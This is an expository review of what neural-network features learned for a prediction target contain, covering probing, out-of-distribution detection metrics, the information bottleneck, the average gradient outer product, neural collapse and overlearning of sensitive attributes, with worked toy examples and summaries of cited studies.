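# What features learned for a prediction target capture, and what novelty in feature space reveals

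## Features, prediction targets and novelty: the terms needed

A neural network trained to predict something turns each input into a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into a prediction. Each number in the list is a *feature*, and the whole list is the network's *representation* of the input. Engineers often reuse features for tasks the network wasn't trained for, such as sorting images into new categories, comparing two collections of data, or detecting inputs unlike anything in the training set. How well this works depends on what the features contain, which depends at least partly on what the network learned to predict.

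*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then shown an airplane. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog". The airplane's features are its values on the network's measurements, which training shaped to separate cats from dogs. A measurement that responds to pointed ears, for example, might also respond to a tail fin. The classifier may then label the airplane with high confidence, as Li and colleagues point out, although airplanes look like neither animal. The network may also compute something about metal or wings, which its task neither required nor prevented.

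The first question is whether the features of a trained network describe the data in general or mainly what the training target needed. The second is what a measurement has found when an input, a dataset or a concept looks new in those features. For example, an airplane could look familiar in the features of a network trained on pets because it really resembles them, or because the network does not compute what sets airplanes apart.

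### From input to prediction

A deep network is a chain of mathematical transformations called *layers*, each applied to the output of the previous one. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) describes deeper layers as building more abstract properties out of less abstract ones. The *target* is what the network learns to predict. Here it is a class label, but other networks predict the outcome of a game or the next word of a text.

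Li and colleagues split the chain near its end. The *encoder* e is everything up to the next-to-last layer, and its output h = e(x) is the list of features for the input x. The *head* is the last step, which turns h into one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With scores of 4 for cat and 0 for dog, the shares are 98.2% and 1.8%. An airplane's two shares also add up to 1, because the classifier has no third share for "neither".

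*Feature space* is the space whose coordinates are the features. With two features, each input is a point on a plane. Real networks have hundreds of features, but the geometry works the same way. A *novelty score* is a single number calculated from an input's position in this space, and it is higher when the input's features are more unusual compared with those of the training data.

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a component inside the network, such as a neuron, from a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several versions of the internal sense, namely neurons, directions in the space of activations, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations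 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use the word for properties of the input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "cake". Using "features" only for the numbers inside the network and "property" for what is in the input avoids most of the confusion.

### Three meanings of "captures"

Saying that a network "captures" colour could mean three different things, which a toy dataset can distinguish. Each input has a shape value x1, which determines the label (round if x1 is positive, square if it is negative), and a colour value x2. The two values vary independently, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so colour is unrelated to the label. Dittadi calls a factor like colour a nuisance factor, meaning a real source of variation that does not matter for this task but may matter for another.

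Suppose that an encoder outputs the two features h = (x1, 3·x2), and that the head answers "round" whenever the first one is positive.

A property is *decodable* if a *probe*, a small second model, can predict it from the features better than chance. To train a probe, we freeze the original network, run it on examples for which the property is known, and fit the probe to predict the property from the features. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this procedure formally. Shape and colour are both perfectly decodable here. A probe for colour only has to divide the second feature by 3.

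A property is *used* if altering its encoding changes the network's predictions. One test, known as amnesic probing, takes the direction w along which a linear probe finds the property and deletes that part of the features:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Deleting colour turns (x1, 3·x2) into (x1, 0), and no prediction changes. Deleting shape leaves (0, 3·x2), and the head can no longer separate round from square. The toy network therefore uses shape but not colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that in a real network an unchanged prediction is weaker evidence that a property is unused, because a second copy of the information may survive elsewhere. Deleting one property can also damage others.

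The last meaning concerns how much of the spread in the features a property accounts for. Researchers fit a linear regression from the property to the features and compute

R² = 1 − SS_res / SS_tot

where SS_tot is the total squared deviation of the features from their mean and SS_res is the part that the regression leaves unexplained. The two toy features have variances of 1 and 9, so colour accounts for 90% of the variance and shape for 10%. In other words, the property with no effect on the prediction dominates the feature space.

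If the encoder instead outputs (x1, 0.1·x2), colour's share of the variance drops to 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, but a probe can still recover colour exactly by multiplying the second feature by ten. With noise in the features, this would stop working at some point. Colour can therefore be decodable even when it accounts for little of the variance. When it accounts for a large share, it is also decodable, because if colour predicts the features then the features also predict colour.

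Trained networks show the same separations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, studied wav2vec2, a speech network whose base version learned from audio without labels. Probes on that version recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy (averaged over classes) and the individual speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the regression, however, speech sounds accounted for more of the variance than speakers did. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, probes could still recover speech sounds better than the baseline, but leaving phonetic information out of the regression hardly raised the unexplained share of the variance. The share attributed to each property depends on how richly the researchers describe it, so the ranking between properties is less certain than the contrast between decoding and variance.

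In an experiment by Huang and Chang (2025), reported in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, how well a probe could decode information did not match whether the network used it. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and carries 768 numbers for each, to count black shapes on a grid. Then they copied the numbers for one patch from a run on one image into a run on another, and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the count from an object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but copying such patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet copying a single object's patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covers only one network and twenty pairs of artificial images, but one network is enough to show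 that a low probe score does not rule out use. The probe was linear and worked on one patch at a time, so it could have missed information in a more complicated form.

A network can also use two properties equally even though one accounts for much more of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties perfectly, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance just before the output, and the hard one for around 5%.

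This makes it hard to find out what a network relies on by inspecting a good probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true from false in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into 16,384 component directions and deleted some of them. Deleting 16 directions that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own answer flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On held-out statements, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, at 12% against 8.5% with 28 directions in each group.

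Researchers disagree on whether a network "represents" a property it never uses. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, while Lampinen, Chan and Hermann leave it out because checking it throughout training is laborious. Stating which of the three claims someone tested is more informative than arguing over the word "represents".

### What counts as new

*In-distribution* inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs come from a different one. The distinction depends on where an input comes from, not on how unusual it looks. If the training data come from a collection of pet photographs, a photo of a hairless cat from that collection is in-distribution, even if such photos are rare. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection for this reason.

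Distributions can differ in two main ways. A *semantic shift* introduces classes that were absent from the training data. A *covariate shift* changes the appearance of the inputs but not their correct labels; in the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, giving a first encounter with a bicycle as an example of semantic shift and familiar categories at night as an example of covariate shift. For the pet classifier, the airplane is a semantic shift and an ink drawing of a cat is a covariate shift. In the toy dataset, inputs with ordinary shapes but colour values around 6, six standard deviations from the mean, would be a drastic covariate shift.

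*Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the training data, while *far-OOD* inputs clearly differ from it. For the pet classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and an airplane far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) instead calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs only by a semantic shift, and far-OOD if there is also a significant covariate shift. Taken literally, this definition could make airplanes near-OOD if their photographs match the pet pictures in style and quality.

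A more consequential disagreement is over what a detector should flag, which depends on its task. *COOkeD* treats inputs with only a covariate shift, such as a familiar class in unfamiliar light, as in-distribution because a classifier should handle them. On that view, flagging a cat photographed at night is a mistake, one that existing detectors could easily make, according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). But a factory inspecting parts for scratches needs a detector that flags changes in appearance. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this "sensory anomaly detection" and reserves "novelty detection" for finding new classes, usually in order to learn from them.

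### Measuring a detector

A detector compares the novelty score with a threshold and rejects inputs that exceed it. Many papers, including *ImageNet-OOD*, flip the sign of the score, so that a high score means the input is familiar. Papers commonly use two measures of a detector's quality.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. *FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means in-distribution, the convention Yang and colleagues follow.

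Suppose detector A gives twenty in-distribution inputs the novelty scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 and four OOD inputs the scores 8.5, 16.5, 22 and 25. The first OOD score exceeds 8 of the in-distribution scores, the second exceeds 16, and the other two exceed all 20. Detector A therefore orders 64 of the 4 × 20 = 80 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.80. For FPR@95, the threshold must accept 19 of the twenty in-distribution inputs, so it is 19. Two of the four OOD inputs score below it, so FPR@95 is 50%. Detector B gives the in-distribution inputs the same scores but gives every OOD input 16.5.

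| Detector | Scores of the four OOD inputs | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5, 16.5, 22, 25 | 0.80 | 50% |
| B | 16.5, 16.5, 16.5, 16.5 | 0.80 | 100% |

Detector B ranks inputs as well as A does on average, but at this threshold it flags no new inputs. AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds, while FPR@95 measures the false positive rate at one threshold that somebody might set.

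Both figures also depend on which OOD inputs the tester picked. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it with dogs as the new class. A standard score based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537.

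## Why training for a target favours what the target needs

The distance score in Li and colleagues' experiment barely detected dogs, and none of the network's training labels depended on what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Information theory gives a reason to expect training to discard such distinctions, but that reason rests on an assumption that ordinary training does not satisfy. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from how weights and features change during training.

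### Sufficient and minimal features

The *mutual information* between two quantities is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. In a simplified version of the toy dataset, each input x is round or square and red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label y is the shape. The input determines the label, which has two equally likely values, so the mutual information I(x;y) is 1 bit. The mutual information between colour and label is 0 bits because they are independent.

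Let z stand for the features. They are *sufficient* for the target if

I(x;y|z) = 0

which means that someone who already knows the features learns nothing more about the label by looking at the input. For features that depend only on the input, this is equivalent to I(z;y) = I(x;y), the form in which Dittadi states it. Many representations are sufficient, including a plain copy of the input. A *minimal* sufficient representation has the smallest I(x;z) of them all, so it keeps as little about the input as possible without losing anything about the label.

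Let n be a factor independent of the label, such as colour. In four steps, we can derive a limit on what sufficient features can reveal about n.

1. The network computes z from x alone, so z cannot share more information with the label and the factor together than it shares with the input: I(x;z) ≥ I(z;y,n).
2. Information about a pair is the information about one member plus the information about the other once the first is known: I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).
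3. Because the label and the factor are independent, knowing the factor cannot make the features less informative about the label: I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;y).
4. The features are sufficient, so I(z;y) = I(x;y).

Putting these together gives

I(z;n) ≤ I(x;z) − I(x;y)

Features that store both shape and colour have I(x;z) = 2 bits, so the bound on their information about colour is 1 bit, which is the amount they carry. If the features store only shape, I(x;z) is 1 bit and the bound drops to zero. Whenever the input fully determines the label, an encoder could reach the minimum I(x;z) needed to predict the label by outputting only the label. A minimal sufficient representation then carries no information about any factor independent of the label. The domain feature collapse theorem, discussed later as a reason new inputs can look familiar, uses a similar argument.

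The result can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose annotators label every clear photograph correctly but get 40% of blurred ones wrong, and both labels are equally common among clear and blurred photographs. Blur is then independent of the label, but sufficient features must still record it, because the right confidence is 100% for a clear photograph and 60% for a blurred one.

Both definitions are relative to a target. Dittadi points out that features sufficient for one task, or even for several training tasks at once, may lack what another task needs. A minimal representation for the pet classifier would be a single bit, cat or dog, which could not describe an airplane.

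The *information bottleneck* combines the two requirements in one loss, which the encoder should make as small as possible:

I(x;z) − β I(z;y)

Each bit about the input costs 1, and each bit about the label earns β. For the toy dataset with β = 3:

| What the features keep | I(x;z) | I(z;y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
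| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shape alone gives the lowest loss for any β above 1. Below 1, it is cheaper to keep nothing. Keeping colour never pays.

### What ordinary training penalises

Most classifiers train on a different loss, the *cross-entropy*. For one example it is −log q, where q is the softmax share of the correct label, so a cat with a share of 98.2% costs about 0.018 in natural logarithms. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, write the standard training objective as

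(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one of the N examples, f is the network, θ contains all its weights, and λ sets the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. There is no I(x;z) in it. A network that copies colour into a feature that its head ignores has exactly the same cross-entropy as a network that drops colour. The derivation above therefore describes what a minimal representation would contain, but it gives no reason to think that training finds one.

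A small calculation with the original toy dataset, with its shape value x1 and colour value x2, shows what training does instead. To keep the algebra short, let the target be x1 itself and the loss half the squared error. The encoder has four weights:

first feature = a·x1 + b·x2

second feature = c·x1 + d·x2

The head outputs the first feature and ignores the second. The gradient of the average loss is then a − 1 for the weight a, and b for the weight b. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so a goes to 1 and b goes to 0. The gradient is zero for c and d because the second feature doesn't affect the prediction, so if d starts at 3, it stays at 3.

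The loss alone removes colour from the prediction but leaves it in the features. Weight decay shrinks d in proportion to its size, so after training for a time t, d = 3e^(−λt) and colour's share of the variance fades. However, d never reaches zero, so colour stays decodable if there is no noise. Starting from tiny weights has a similar effect without any penalty, since a still grows to 1 while d stays tiny.

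### The dispute over compression

Whether real networks discard information has been controversial since 2017, when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that training has two phases. A network first fits the labels, then, in the "compression" phase, discards information about the input that the task does not require. Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the disagreement to measurement in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. If a network without randomness gives every input its own list of features, the list identifies the input, so in principle no information is lost. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained changing values for information by sorting activations into bins. Activations of 0.11 and 0.14 count as identical if the bins are 0.1 wide, but as different if they are 0.01 wide. Saxe and colleagues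 argued that the apparent compression depended on this estimator and on the network's activation function.

Kleinman and colleagues measured *usable information* instead:

I_u(z;y) = H(y) − L

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about y before seeing the features, and L is the cross-entropy of a small decoder network on test examples. Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information, so a value of zero means that this decoder extracted no information about y, though the features may still contain some.

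In their first task, a network received a description of a checkerboard with red and green squares, along with the colours of a left and a right target. It had to output the side of the target that matched the board's dominant colour. The network needs the dominant colour to work out the side, but the two are independent because the targets swap colours at random. After training from random weights, the last layer of a small network held 1 bit of usable information about the side and about zero about the colour, while earlier layers held more about the colour. When the researchers first trained the network to report the colour for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and then switched to the side, the last layer held less colour information than before the switch, but the colour could still be decoded from it.

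Their second task used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten numbered classes. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to predict only whether the class number was odd or even. Usable information about the original ten classes followed the pattern Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed. It first rose, although the training labels didn't include those classes, then fell around epoch 100, until the last layer held no usable information about the classes beyond odd or even.

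But the fall depended on the training settings. It occurred with batches of 128 or fewer images per update, but not with larger ones. It also required a fairly high learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. At an initial rate of 0.01, information about the ten classes rose and stayed high, and the network reached 95.8% accuracy. In two runs at higher rates, that information was lost, and accuracy was 96.5% and 96.8%. Two networks with the same target and nearly the same accuracy can thus differ in whether their last layer separates cats from dogs, which both have odd class numbers. A different architecture, All-CNN, lost most but not all of the extra information.

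These experiments suggest that compression happens but is not inevitable. The target determines which information a network can lose without making its predictions worse, but whether the network loses it also depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

### The average gradient outer product

Usable information concerns one property at a time, which somebody has to choose in advance. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) shows how strongly the output depends on every direction of the input at once. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and the AGOP is the average of these matrices over the training data:

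AGOP = (1/N) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the function's average squared sensitivity to one input. For f(x) = x1, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the AGOP has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The second input, colour, therefore gets weight zero, no matter how much it varies in the data.

For a layer with weight matrix W, the matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer passes on each direction of its input. For the toy encoder (x1, 3·x2), WᵀW has diagonal entries 1 and 9, so the encoder passes on colour more strongly than shape.

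Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, conjectured that the two matrices match in trained networks. Their conjecture is the *Neural Feature Ansatz*, an ansatz being an educated guess that one then checks. Later versions include a power s:

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^s

These gradients are with respect to the layer's input. If the ansatz holds, each layer amplifies the directions the output depends on and suppresses the rest. The encoder (x1, 3·x2) violates the ansatz for every s, since no positive power of 0 is 9. It therefore rules out some networks that predict perfectly.

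Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it on networks that classified photographs of celebrities. In the first layer, the correlation between the two matrices was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. For these tasks, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. This removes the kind of leftover that remained in the second feature of the toy encoder, so the tabular correlations reflect what training added more than what the layer contained.

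Part of the correlation is also built in. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, write the AGOP as WᵀKW, where K is the matrix of average gradient products at the layer's output. W appears in both of the matrices under comparison. They trained a network on the target

y = x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 + x4x5 + x5x1

with additional inputs that had no effect on y. The target's own gradient matrix has zeros in every row and column for those additional inputs, and the trained network's WᵀW came to resemble it. The correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation was still 0.53. So the fair comparison for 0.93 is 0.53 and not 0. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute the rest to gradient descent itself. Each update changes W in the directions to which the output is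 currently sensitive, which brings W into line with K.

The target "needs", in this sense, whatever predicts the label in the training data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, and the AGOP was large around the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. The network relied more on the eyes than on the lips, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

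### Proofs and counterexamples

For linear networks, the ansatz follows from a short calculation. Consider two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with starting weights that are "balanced", meaning W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Gradient descent in infinitely small steps preserves the balance. Hence

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of the AGOP. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to L layers, where the power is 1/L. They also proved that weight decay makes the ansatz true in the long run for unbalanced starting weights, with an error that shrinks exponentially, much as colour does in the toy encoder.

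With nonlinear neurons the ansatz can fail. Tansley and colleagues consider the target max(0, x1) + max(0, x2), which adds the positive parts of two inputs. Two neurons, one for each input, can compute it exactly, and WᵀW is then the identity matrix. If the inputs fall equally often in all four quadrants, the AGOP has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of 1/4, because both inputs affect the output in a quarter of cases. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. The ansatz holds exactly if we add a third neuron that responds to both inputs and to which the head gives zero weight. The counterexample shows that the ansatz is not a general law, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that training favours relevant information, since both inputs matter to this target.

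Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a relation that is exact, provided that training with weight decay has converged. At that point the gradient of the full objective is zero, so λW plus the gradient of the average loss is zero. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ

where h(xᵢ) is the layer's input for example i and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. In other words, weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, and a weight survives only if the loss pushes back. For the toy encoder's colour weight d there is no push, so the only possible end point is d = 0. The relation need not hold before convergence, and in their experiments the match was poor for most of training.

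They also constructed a dataset on which this relation holds but the ansatz fails. The input is (1, 1, 0, 0) in all but about one case in 100,000, and the target is 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4. On the common input, the output responds only to x1 and x2, so these dominate the AGOP. But computing the function takes larger weights for x3 and x4, whose product has the larger coefficient. After training, the cosine similarity of the AGOP to WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact relation. Such data wouldn't arise by accident, but the example shows that an average over the training data can hide a direction that accounts for most of the network's weights.

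In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied targets that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. They used kernel ridge regression, which compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity and learns no features in the usual sense. They proved that the AGOP of the fitted predictor can still recover the relevant directions, even when it predicts poorly. With m inputs and a polynomial target of degree 4, accurate prediction takes on the order of m⁴ examples, but m^2.5 are enough to find the relevant directions if the parts of the target up to degree 2 already involve all of them. For m = 100, that would be 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, although the theorem applies only to the limit of large m and to inputs whose entries are each 1 or −1. A partly trained predictor can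 therefore already indicate which directions matter, which may help to explain why selection starts early.

Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether WᵀW and the AGOP share eigenvectors, regardless of their eigenvalues, which is a weaker condition than the ansatz. In the experiments, relative error fell roughly a thousandfold, but one source of mismatch, the interaction between the weights and the neurons' switching pattern, did not shrink. In the interior layers of deeper networks, the total mismatch was small because large terms cancelled. Nyström concludes that alignment varies with layer and scale and is not a universal consequence of training.

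A more basic limitation is that the AGOP at the network's input depends only on the function the network computes. The 2026 paper *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* proves that networks with different hidden representations can fit the same target exactly and have the same gradient matrix. For example, networks with the toy encoders (x1, 3·x2) and (x1, 0) can both compute f(x) = x1. The AGOP therefore shows which directions the output depends on, but this is linked to what the features contain only where the ansatz holds.

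### Neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier often shows a more extreme form of selection called *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears in the final phase of training a large network, when the network already fits its training data. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) focus on two of its properties in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*. The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean, and the class means spread out evenly. In the standard arrangement for C classes, once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have the same length and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1).

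With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. The centred means of C classes add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and together they span at most C − 1 directions. The pet classifier has two classes, so its training features would lie on a single line, with all the cats at one point and all the dogs at another. For a ten-class ResNet-18, the training features would vary along 9 directions in a 512-dimensional space.

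Complete collapse would make the features of the training examples minimal as well as sufficient, because they would take only one distinct value for each label. The usual explanation for collapse treats the last-layer features as free variables and shows that collapse is the best arrangement for several common losses. Beaglehole and colleagues object that this ignores the training data and most of the network.

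They propose the AGOP as the mechanism. For f(x) = x1, multiplying the inputs by the square root of the AGOP deletes x2, so inputs with the same shape value land on the same point whatever their colour. To test this on real images, they built networks without ordinary training. At each layer, they fitted a kernel predictor to the labels, multiplied the data by the square root of its AGOP and applied a random nonlinear map. After 18 such layers, the data were close to complete collapse on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The AGOP step produced all of the reduction in within-class spread, while the random map increased the spread. In ordinary networks with small starting weights, most of the reduction came from the part of each weight matrix that WᵀW determines, which the ansatz links to the AGOP.

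Collapse is incomplete under several conditions. It progresses with depth, so earlier layers keep more variation within each class. When class sizes are unequal, the class means need not form the regular arrangement, although Beaglehole and colleagues' layer-by-layer networks did collapse on a strongly imbalanced set of house-number photographs. Training settings also matter: Kleinman and colleagues' odd-or-even network trained at the low learning rate cannot have collapsed fully, because a decoder could still tell apart classes that shared a label.

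Collapse is also a limit that training approaches, and it describes only the training examples, so an input from an unseen class does not have to land on any class mean. Even for familiar classes, a small spread around the mean can carry information, as colour did in the toy encoder (x1, 0.1·x2). Features that look collapsed on a plot may therefore hold a good deal of information that decoding experiments (next section) can detect.

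## What networks keep that their target does not need

A classifier only has to separate its classes, but researchers can often read much more than the class from its features. For example, a probe can predict race from the last layer of a network trained to recognise gender in photographs. It is harder to establish how much of this information comes from training, because a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

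### Training and checking a probe

Most probes are linear. For a property with K possible values, the probe computes K scores from the features h,

scores = Vh + c

and turns them into shares with the softmax function. Training adjusts V and c to reduce the cross-entropy. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen. The minimum standard is guessing. If 80% of the faces in a dataset belong to men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time without using the features at all.

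An untrained network is a stricter comparison. None of its features are learned, but random weights usually mix the input without erasing it. A random encoder might turn the toy input (x1, x2) into (0.3·x1 − 1.2·x2, 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2), and a linear probe can recover colour by combining these two outputs. If a probe recovers a property equally well before and after training, its score isn't evidence that training put the property there.

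Shuffling the property's labels and retraining the probe catches a different problem, which is information leaking between the training and test examples. With 512 features, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of two labels to 513 training examples, so perfect accuracy on those examples means little. On new examples, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing. If it does better, information has leaked. For instance, medical datasets often contain several scans per patient, and one patient's scans can end up in both sets. If we give each patient a random label and the probe still predicts the labels of unseen scans, it must be using features that identify the patients.

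A probe's score also depends on its capacity. Suppose the property to be decoded from the simplified toy dataset, where shapes are round or square and red or blue, is "either red and round or blue and square". A linear probe on shape and colour can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a probe with a hidden layer can get all four. Kleinman and colleagues recommend choosing the decoder to suit the question, since a linear one measures how accessible the information is and a high-capacity one comes closer to measuring all the information present. But if the features were just a copy of the photograph, a large enough probe could learn to recognise anything in it without any help from the network. A high score from a large probe therefore means little unless the same probe does worse on an untrained network.

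### Irrelevant properties in controlled images

In natural photographs, properties such as shape and colour are often correlated, so a network may keep colour because it helps to predict the label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) removed this correlation by making their own images. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Their Navon dataset shows large letters made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter treated as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one property at a time, then fitted linear probes for all the properties.

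The untrained networks already preserved much of the information about image features. On Navon images, where guessing gives 4.3%, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer recovered both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy. Accuracy fell through the next two layers but was still above chance in the second, just before the output. For ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before the final pooling step, which averages over image positions, and slightly lower afterwards. On Trifeature images, where guessing gives 14.3%, probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately.

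Training made the target property easier to decode wherever decoding was not already perfect. The irrelevant properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but decoding stayed above chance. In AlexNet, both before and after training, they were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and harder to decode from each layer after that.

Part of the decline across layers may come from the architecture. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's two layers before the output from the standard 4,096 units each to 29 for Trifeature and 95 for Navon. The decline also appeared in untrained networks, as we would expect if narrow random layers lose information. They left the effect of width to future work. Comparing trained and untrained networks at the same layer avoids this problem, and the results support the view that training suppresses features the target does not need,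 but only partly.

Whether a network keeps a property it doesn't need also depends on how simple the property is. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary inputs containing two properties, one that a linear layer can extract and one that requires checking whether two inputs differ. Probes on the last hidden layer could read the simple property fairly accurately even when it was useless for predicting the label. They could also read individual input values with around 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes could reliably read the difficult property only when the network was using it, and a probe with its own hidden layer did little better. So a network can easily keep an irrelevant property that is close to the raw input, but it is less likely to compute a complicated one that doesn't help it predict its target.

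Information that the target does not need can also become easier to read with depth. Hermann and Lampinen cite *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (Hong, Yamins and colleagues, 2016), a study of properties such as an object's position, size and pose, which do not determine its category. The ventral stream is a visual pathway in the brain. Probes can decode such properties from networks trained only to recognise categories. Later layers cannot add information about the input, but as Kleinman and colleagues point out, they can make existing information more usable, for example by turning a complicated pattern of pixels into a single number for position.

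### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested networks trained on photographs, text and medical records for "overlearning", in which a network trained for a simple target also learns to recognise properties outside that target. Their probes had two hidden layers and took the network's last layer before the output as input.

They also tried to remove the extra information by "censoring" the features during training. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to predict the unwanted property from the features, while the main network learns to make those predictions fail. The information-theoretic version penalizes information in the features about the input and about the unwanted property. The table shows the probe's accuracy at predicting the property, in percent.

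| Dataset | Target | Property probed | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | gender | race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 |
| FaceScrub | gender | identity | 1.42 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 |
| Places365 | indoor or outdoor | type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 |
| Health records | mortality index above zero | age range | 16.00 | 32.52 | 32.00 | 26.60 |
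| Twitter | author's age | author | 6.93 | 38.46 | 34.27 | – |
| Yelp | review score | author | 15.88 | 33.09 | 27.32 | – |
| PIPA | identity | two faces from the same photo | 68.50 | 87.95 | 69.96 | 82.02 |

In some rows, the target itself gives information about the property. A person's identity determines the gender label, so features that predict gender must contain some information about identity, though not necessarily much. Someone who knew only the gender could guess the most common man or woman and be right at most 2.84% of the time, twice the accuracy of guessing without it. The FaceScrub probe reached 33.65%. The same calculation for Places365 gives at most 2.74%, so the 2.29% accuracy left after information-theoretic censoring could come entirely from knowing whether the scene is indoors.

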